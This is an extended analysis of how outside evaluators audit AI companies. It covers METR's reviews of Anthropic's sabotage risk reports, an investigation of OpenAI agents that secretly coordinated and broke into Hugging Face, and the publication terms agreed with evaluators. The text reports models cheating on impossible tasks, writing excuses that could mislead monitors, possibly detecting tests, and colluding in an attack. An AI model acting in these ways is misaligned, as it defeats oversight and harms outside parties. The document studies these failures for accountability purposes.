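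An evaluator can answer in advance the objection that it tested the wrong version by testing several configurations of the same model. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of biological capabilities on variants that shared one underlying model. One variant had no biological safeguards, one had only the outer classifiers turned off, and others had the full protections that customers get. When asked for help evading the screening of DNA orders, the variant with only the outer classifiers off refused 2.1 per cent of the time, while the fully protected variants refused every time.

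The gap shows which layer of safeguards was blocking the requests. The report also gives the rate for the public product, so nobody could present the 2.1 per cent as that rate. OpenAI could not dismiss the figure as irrelevant either, because SecureBio points out that attackers might get past the classifiers and that trusted customers might have them turned off. Before releasing the model, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request even without classifiers.

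### How to test a scope objection

An audited organisation has a good objection when the auditor's conclusion covers more than the auditor tested. If the auditor counted only head-office releases but wrote that "the company does not test its products", the auditor can meet the objection by changing the sentence to mention the head office. Often other people overstate the finding, and an organisation that objects only to a headline should complain to the newspaper. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tried to prevent such overstatement after the December test. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results were not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

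If the conclusion does not go beyond the test, the next step is to work out whether the missing part could change it, which sometimes takes only simple arithmetic. For example, the software company might have made 100 releases, of which the auditor checked 80 and found that 20 had no safety test. The company says the other 20 releases came from its most careful office. If all of those were tested, the share of releases without a test falls from 25 to 20 per cent, and the finding still holds. If none were, the share is 40 per cent. The company's objection would matter a great deal if the question were whether the share exceeded 22 per cent.

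The same reasoning applies to the missing classifiers in AISI's September test. Including them could easily reverse a conclusion about how safe the released product is, but their absence would not affect a comparison between Astra and the older models if AISI tested all of them under the same conditions. COMPAS is harder because the missing measure does reverse the verdict and no further testing will help, so the auditor has to defend the choice of standard openly.

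A company has a weak claim that missing evidence discredits an audit if it could have supplied that evidence and chose not to. Amazon complained that outsiders had not properly tested Rekognition's face matching, but it had not submitted the product to the standard tests run by NIST, the US government's measurement institute. Amazon said the design of its cloud service did not allow this, which may have been true. Companies can also have good reasons to refuse access, such as customers' privacy or the security of a model. Auditors should record what they asked for, when they asked and what reason the company gave for refusing, and print this beside the company's objection.

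## What changed in AI evaluations after the developers commented?

AISI had already published its results when OpenAI remarked that AISI had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's model. Developers can have more influence earlier, while the evaluator's text is still a draft. Readers can see what the comments changed only if they have the text from both before and after. METR has published two such pairs, both from reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. For other evaluations, the public gets the final version and whatever the evaluators choose to say about their revisions.

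Anthropic writes the risk report that METR reviews, so both sides can revise their documents. METR criticises the report, Anthropic answers questions or edits it, and METR then edits its review. An issue can disappear from the review because Anthropic fixed the report, supplied information METR lacked, or persuaded METR to drop a sound objection.

### The pilot of October 2025

Anthropic sent METR a draft report on 20 August 2025. The draft argued that the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), both the report and the review went through several revisions before publication on 28 October.

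METR calls an issue minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty but does not overturn the conclusion, and critical if it is likely to affect the conclusion. An earlier version of the review had 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version has 3 and 9. Some of those 12 were new, so METR dropped more than 11 of the original 23. METR says Anthropic's final report addressed many of them, but it did not publish the earlier version or list the issues it dropped.

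The most important correction came from a question METR asked about Anthropic's training. Anthropic had relied partly on checking its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for signs of bad intentions. That evidence is weaker if training has penalised a model for writing certain things, because the model may learn to leave them out without changing how it acts. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

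METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers against what Anthropic's employees believed. Anthropic let METR interview staff who had not seen the answers, but METR had managed to interview only one by publication. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but this is reassuring only about what that one employee knew.

The exchange slightly changed what Anthropic disclosed. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. The public report then mentioned that METR had received an estimate of how much the computing behind the models had grown. METR approved of keeping the estimate itself private, although it could not directly verify the figure.

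METR agreed that the risk was low, but it still thought Opus 4 might pursue misaligned goals without writing about them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) replied for Anthropic that they largely agreed with METR's review and an internal one, but did not endorse every concern and thought more time could have settled some of the disagreements. This is the least informative kind of partial concurrence, because their announcement does not identify the concerns they reject. They also said the process supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models, which are intended to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

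Anthropic reviewed METR's text once more before publication to check for confidential information, and made no changes. METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of this review. That statement covers only the last stage, which came after the two sides had been revising for two months.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

METR was more open about its next review. It received Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then published a review of each version. It recommends the February review because that review covers the report as METR originally received it (METR, 2026).

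An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists every issue METR removed after Anthropic's revisions. It includes two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that private correspondence had already resolved. Many of the first eight concerned gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. For example, Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would mainly come from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR objected that they could also come from other stages, such as the initial training on large amounts of text. In the March review, METR dropped this objection and moved from mostly agreeing to agreeing with the claim that Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce such goals. No other claim's rating changed in METR's summary tables.

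METR removed some issues without withdrawing the evidence behind them. In February, METR noted that Opus 4.6 often writes excuses for incomplete work, such as calling it "directionally correct". METR thought this might indicate a tendency to mislead a monitor, and cited it against a sentence in Anthropic's report. In March, METR no longer listed this as an issue, presumably because Anthropic had revised the sentence, but it still included the habit in its list of clearly misaligned behaviour.

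METR also removed its specific complaint that Anthropic should state, in testable terms, which capabilities sabotage would require. However, its summary of major objections still refers to a "relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about the tasks Opus 4.6 could perform.

Readers can find other changes only by comparing the two documents. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to be equally well behaved. In February METR answered that the differences in scale and training were "significant enough" to prevent it from drawing much assurance from Opus 4.5. By March METR had changed this to "plausibly significant enough" and dropped its request for experimental evidence. The appendix mentions that METR updated the text of a few issues, but it lists only the issues that METR removed completely.

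Anthropic had also influenced the February version by answering more than two dozen questions from METR. METR marks three minor issues as resolved by this correspondence and one significant issue as reduced to minor. In one case, METR had asked for an analysis of whether the model writes down its reasoning when it decides to cheat on impossible tasks, and Anthropic replied that the model generally does. In another, METR asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic's explanation satisfied METR but is not public.

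Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In one of its answers, it told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught. METR's reaction seems right, because a mistake that made the model look dangerous is still a sign that Anthropic's experiments can go wrong.

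During the final check of the review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR says the omitted information was not important to any of its major conclusions. Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, a power METR says it wants to remove from future arrangements.

### The disagreement over evaluation awareness

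Anthropic's revisions did not resolve METR's main objection, which was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests. It argued that generating new scenarios for each run, and adapting them when the model did something surprising, largely reduced the risk. It also set up scenarios that might tempt a misaligned model to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning.

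METR expected that the model could recognise these scenarios and traps as artificial. If it can, its good behaviour in them reveals little unless somebody measures how often the model suspects a test and how that changes its behaviour. METR's argument is stronger, because new scenarios stop a model from memorising the answers but can still look artificial.

METR rated its agreement with Anthropic's claim as "uncertain" in February and again in March. It had also raised evaluation awareness as a significant issue in the 2025 pilot. The doubt also weakened Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight ways it thought sabotage might occur, including a model poisoning its successors' training data.

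METR nevertheless agreed in both versions that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This is decent evidence against frequent misbehaviour but much weaker evidence against rare misbehaviour. Incidents can also go unnoticed for months, as Anthropic's January 2026 test incident did.

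### The review of automated research

METR next reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

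METR had already complained in the Opus 4.6 review that this slightly overstated the results. Three employees had first answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible, and they changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them again. METR wrote in both versions that all five had changed to negative answers. It then learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted that answer as a no because the employee "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing. Anthropic's explanation therefore corrected METR's error and gave METR a new finding against Anthropic.

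METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two versions of the review on 27 April. The original covers the risk report as it stood that day. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the updated version, which takes account of edits METR expected Anthropic to make. METR removed the significant issue about the missing answer because it expected Anthropic to disclose it. It also removed a minor issue about Anthropic omitting the word "modest" when describing the software improvements.

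METR's updated review gave Anthropic credit for corrections the company had not yet published. Government auditors would normally wait until the auditee had made the change. To reduce the risk of crediting corrections that Anthropic might not make as expected, METR also published the original review, recommended it to readers, and promised another review if Anthropic's final edits materially affected METR's opinions.

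The expected edits did not address METR's central criticism. The lowest chance an employee could select in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so somebody who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have given the same answer as somebody who thought it was one in a thousand. Even 16 identical answers could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have nudged employees towards ruling the capability out, and doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

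METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's original report, but said it would likely disagree if it had to rely only on the evidence in that report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

The counts below come from METR's own figures for the pilot and from the issues itemised in its later reviews.

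| Review | Significant issues, earlier version | Significant issues, later version | Minor issues, earlier version | Minor issues, later version | METR's overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2025 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 9 | Agreed in the published version; earlier version unpublished |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 8 | 6 | 15 | 9 | Agreed in both |
| Automated research | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Agreed in both, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

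In both published pairs, Anthropic removed a higher proportion of the minor issues than of the significant ones. It may have chosen the easiest fixes, or it may have lacked time for the rest. Missing experiments take longer to fix than unclear sentences, and Anthropic had only six days between METR's draft on Opus 4.6 and its own revised report.

### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their methods in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. None of them took payment from OpenAI.

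The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. Six resembled questions METR had proposed earlier for such investigations, such as what the agents' reasoning was and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The investigators found that it had, because many of the tasks were impossible and this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was reasonable, but it was also the one most likely to identify a cause other than the model. The agreement left out three of METR's earlier questions: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing them.

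The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data. During the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tested how complete this set was by taking 100 random messages from the board the agents used to communicate. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agent that wrote the message in only three cases. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then tried to trace about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and succeeded with a quarter of them.

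On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators estimated that their data now covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on it. They had previously been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent, but could now trace virtually any message to its author. Wijk and colleagues say they significantly expanded and revised their report because of the return visits. In this case the evaluators raised the objections, and OpenAI responded with better evidence, which it could have withheld by keeping to the original two days.

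The investigators still could not query the research model that caused most of the damage, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. If that is true, OpenAI had no researcher access to share with them, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The published text marks several redactions, including details of how the company trained and used the research model. The investigators state at the top that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement.

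OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality. Wijk and colleagues say that they made "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Corrections are what a right of reply is for, and edits for clarity are usually harmless. Changes of emphasis are harder to judge, because they can alter what a reader remembers without removing any facts. For example, a draft that opens with an attack on another company and a final version that opens with the developer's cooperation could contain identical information, and the redaction statement would be true of both.

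The published version doesn't look heavily softened. Its first finding is that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated in secret and about 700 joined the attack. It also says the agents realised they were acting unethically. But the investigators have not published their earlier draft, so outsiders can't tell whether it was harsher.

Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says commentators criticised the investigation's limits. They asked why the investigators had only six days on site, and why OpenAI restricted them to the attack on Hugging Face when its agents had also hacked their way across OpenAI's own network. These criticisms concern OpenAI's terms more than the investigators' conduct, and the investigators had disclosed the limits themselves.

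OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, but the report is not a management response. The outside investigators did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims, so readers have to compare the two accounts themselves.

### Transparency scores and questionnaires

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies a more standardised right of reply. It scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers collected public information on ten developers, then showed each one its draft scores and let it contest them. The final scores averaged 37 out of 100.

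A developer can win this sort of dispute by pointing to a public document that the researchers overlooked, which corrects the score, or by publishing something new. For example, a company with a draft score of 40 might point to three overlooked documents and raise its score to 43, because the draft was wrong. If it then publishes answers on 17 more indicators, its score rises to 60, even though the draft was right about those 17 when the researchers wrote it.

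For the second edition, in May 2024, the researchers asked developers to submit reports on their own practices. The average score rose to 58 across 14 developers. Each developer disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before, so much of the improvement came from new disclosure prompted by the scoring process. The average fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, but the researchers had changed both the indicators and the mix of companies, so the two results aren't directly comparable. These averages also don't measure how much scores changed because developers contested them.

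The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, hears from companies at an earlier stage. For its AI Safety Index, it sends them a questionnaire about their safety practices, and a panel of outside experts grades them using their answers and public evidence. The answers can supply facts the panel would otherwise miss, but companies can't use them to dispute grades that haven't been given yet. Some companies have not answered the questionnaire, so the panel knows more about some companies' practices than others'.

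### What the missing drafts hide

Even the pairs of versions that METR published can miss early changes. METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements about automated research on 25 March, but the version it calls original dates from 27 April. If Anthropic persuaded METR to drop an objection in those five weeks, the comparison won't show it. The Opus 4.6 pair is better in this respect because METR marked the issues it dropped or downgraded during the correspondence.

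Anthropic's side of these exchanges is also mostly unpublished. Readers can see METR's summaries of what it learned, but usually not Anthropic's wording or supporting evidence. They therefore can't tell whether METR softened a sentence or dropped an issue because Anthropic gave it good evidence, because Anthropic kept pressing, or because METR wanted to avoid conflict.

A vetoed review would be even harder to study. But Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout both 2026 reviews, that it was reviewing the reports, so if Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders could at least have noticed that a promised review never appeared.

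Sometimes there is no outside review to compare. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

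## Who controls what an outside evaluator of an AI company may publish?

The terms between an AI company and an outside evaluator determine whether the company can only respond to a report or can also remove parts of it or block its publication. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing anything. By October, Anthropic had given up that power over METR, but not over every evaluator. In November, OpenAI agreed to different terms with each of four evaluators.

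### Comment, redaction and approval

A company with a comment right can reply to a report but can't change it. A redaction right lets the company remove confidential material, and an approval right lets it decide whether the report is published.

Suppose the auditor of the invented software company writes, "4 of 12 releases had no safety test, because managers used a hidden setting to skip it." If the company has only the right to comment, it can write a letter saying that three of the four were security patches, and the auditor prints the letter with the report. Readers see both the auditor's count and the company's objection. If the company can redact confidential information, it can black out everything after "because" on the grounds that knowing about the setting would help hackers. Readers still see the count, but they can no longer judge whether the recommendation fits the cause. If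 the company has the right to approve the report, it can withhold approval until the sentence reads, "Most releases had a safety test." The new sentence is accurate, since 8 of the 12 releases had one, and it appears under the auditor's name.

Readers give a company's letter less weight because they know the company has an interest in the matter, but they can't do the same with an edit they don't know about. An edit is still the better way to fix a miscount, provided the auditor explains the change, as GAO must when the change is significant.

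Evaluators who work inside a company learn mostly things that the public doesn't know, so a company that may redact any "non-public information" can remove nearly all their evidence and leave the conclusions unsupported. If it may redact only customers' data and legal advice, it has to leave most of the evidence in.

Companies also have influence that isn't written into any contract. Staff at METR and Redwood Research edited their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. The two organisations said they had worried that the report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. According to Reuters, they said this risk shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. OpenAI therefore benefited from being able to refuse the next investigation, without having to threaten to do so.

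### What the companies promised and what they sought

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". In an open letter that month, evaluators set out their minimum conditions, which were independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

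In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, Reuters reported in mid-October, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that embedded staff could take trade secrets to a rival. One of the two people said the ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One person said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

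Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models work and the two sides built a relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

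Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers' reports. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text, but a company can give that up and still keep broad power to cut parts of it. Reuters based its account of the talks on unnamed people, who may have wanted publicity to strengthen the evaluators' bargaining position. But it had also seen a contract, and it reported that the language developers already use in some contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies often put such clauses in their contracts with suppliers. They do more harm in an evaluator's contract, because the evaluator's job is to inform the public.

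OpenAI set strict terms that summer when METR and Redwood tested its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell what, if anything, OpenAI cut. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

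Earlier in the year, METR had used a better arrangement for its pilot assessment of four developers. It wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The developers could still hold back an important fact, but they had less opportunity to bargain over how METR described the facts they released.

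### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its new terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
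- Evaluators in the third tier have access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

METR is in the third tier. Its six embedded staff can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices.

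Anthropic can require redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture (how its models are built), according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Customer data will rarely matter to a judgement about how dangerous a model is. Architecture could matter more, because a model's design can affect whether people can read its reasoning, and METR's reviews have relied heavily on that reasoning. But Reuters lists the same three areas as off limits to METR. If METR never sees the architecture, Anthropic will seldom need to redact it, and the restriction is on what METR can investigate rather than on what it can publish. METR says its report will describe such limits.

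METR can publicly describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the material. For example, it could write that Anthropic cut two sentences about a model's architecture and that one of them would have helped readers judge the main finding. Readers would then know to trust that finding less, even though they couldn't see the evidence. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) compared the public version with the unredacted one and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

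SecureBio is in the first tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review, which covers the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Needing approval gives SecureBio a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic, and wanting those extra rights may give it another. Anthropic has a better case for control here than in most fields, because a careless paragraph about biological weapons could help someone make one. But a right to redact dangerous details would address that risk just as well, without letting Anthropic suppress a review for being unflattering.

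Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic had announced as its first embedded evaluator, was still working out its access and reporting terms in October. Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage and came with more limited publication rights. Amodei's September statement, as quoted by Reuters, made no exception for new partners.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The access may well be similar, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can end it.

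### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It gave each of them a defined subject.

Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims, quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi: that training did not encourage such subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it while OpenAI was using them internally, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI gives Apollo access only for testing these claims, and only for particular models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

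METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI said it had only a preliminary agreement with METR for a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring system.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right. Such work can be useful, but an organisation whose main job is to help the company's researchers isn't auditing them. Mowshowitz notes a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

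Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and office space. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

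If Transluce asks for 10 sets of test records and gets 4, its readers will therefore know that 6 are missing.

Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce's announcement doesn't say how long OpenAI has to read the report. A firm deadline like GAO's would matter because a company can weaken a report considerably by delaying its review until a newer model has replaced the one the report describes.

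Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep quiet about unreleased models, but this is the most serious restriction in Transluce's terms because a model that OpenAI never sells can still harm people outside the company. An internal research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found a similar model deceiving its monitors, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

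Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company, then to executives and the committee, though it can also approach the committee directly. If the committee reads the full findings, it will be well placed to notice whether OpenAI cut something because it was embarrassing. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so Transluce has no outside body to appeal to.

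### Conversations and attestation

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for three days in May. If Apollo has access to the logs and finds a gap, it can publish the finding on its own evidence. If it can't access the logs, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's remark. OpenAI might confirm it, or correct it because the engineer misremembered and the system was down for three hours. OpenAI might also refuse, in which case Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something, but not what the engineer said.

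The rule has a fair purpose, since a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual guess its staff make. But a government auditor who can't get a document can still report what officials said and describe it as testimony, whereas Apollo would be unable to report what the company's staff said. Attestation therefore helps correct mistakes, but it works badly for facts the company would rather not confirm.

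OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone outside the approved group approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to tell the assessors about a problem that managers have ignored would therefore have to let the company know first.

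### The two companies compared

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before publication | Required in the first tier, which includes SecureBio; not required in the second or third, which includes METR | Not sought over the full text of reports, according to OpenAI |
| What the company can remove | From METR's reports, narrow categories such as customer data, privileged information and some architecture details | Confidential or other non-public information; Transluce also can't publish results on internal-only models |
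| What evaluators can say about removals | METR can describe their nature and dispute whether they are justified | Apollo and Transluce can explain how they affect the conclusions |
| Scope | METR covers risks, incidents and practices; SecureBio covers one chapter of a risk report | Apollo has four claims, METR one training run and Transluce a selection of alignment tests |
| Access to systems | For METR, close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, records and documents |
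| Access to staff | Employees encouraged to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo speaks to staff whom OpenAI has approved |

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its position gives the clearest comparison. It can examine Anthropic's practices in general, but at OpenAI it starts with a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for such assessments. Other evaluators may be no worse off at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Transluce controls the wording of its report at OpenAI, while SecureBio needs permission to publish its review of Anthropic's chapter.

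### Employee-like access and trade secrets

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says the access it received is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the assessors could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack.

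Slack could be particularly useful for finding out why a model failed. A message sent the week before a test might show that a manager knew the model would fail, which the test record would not show. But Slack also contains personal remarks, customers' business and plans for unreleased products, so OpenAI has a stronger reason to protect it than to protect test results. OpenAI could have offered a search of a few relevant channels instead.

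Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and sets different terms for each. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral either. Terms can reasonably differ, because a team studying training needs different records from a team studying monitors, but the differences make it harder for readers to notice when one evaluator has received much less than another for no good reason.

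In its reply to NPR, OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It said it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The industry has no agreed standard for embedded work, though several proposals existed. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard. On 14 October, METR had published terms asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI could have adopted these terms as a trial. Anthropic also had no agreed standard to follow when it gave METR wider access a month earlier.

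The trade-secret argument is stronger. METR staff are now due to see the internal workings of two fierce competitors, and even an honest researcher can't forget how one company trains its models while advising on the other's. The companies could avoid much of this risk by keeping the METR teams separate, which would not affect what either team publishes. Redactions are harder to avoid because some details, such as how training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, would be both valuable to a rival and important to a risk assessment.

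OpenAI also has a legal reason to read drafts closely. In the week of the announcement, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A published finding about OpenAI's safeguards could be cited in that case. OpenAI's lawyers may therefore want to remove some sentences that would not interest a competitor, which would test the agreement not to redact findings merely for being unfavourable.

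### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still finalising these contracts, it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a longer statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising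 safety concerns, and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

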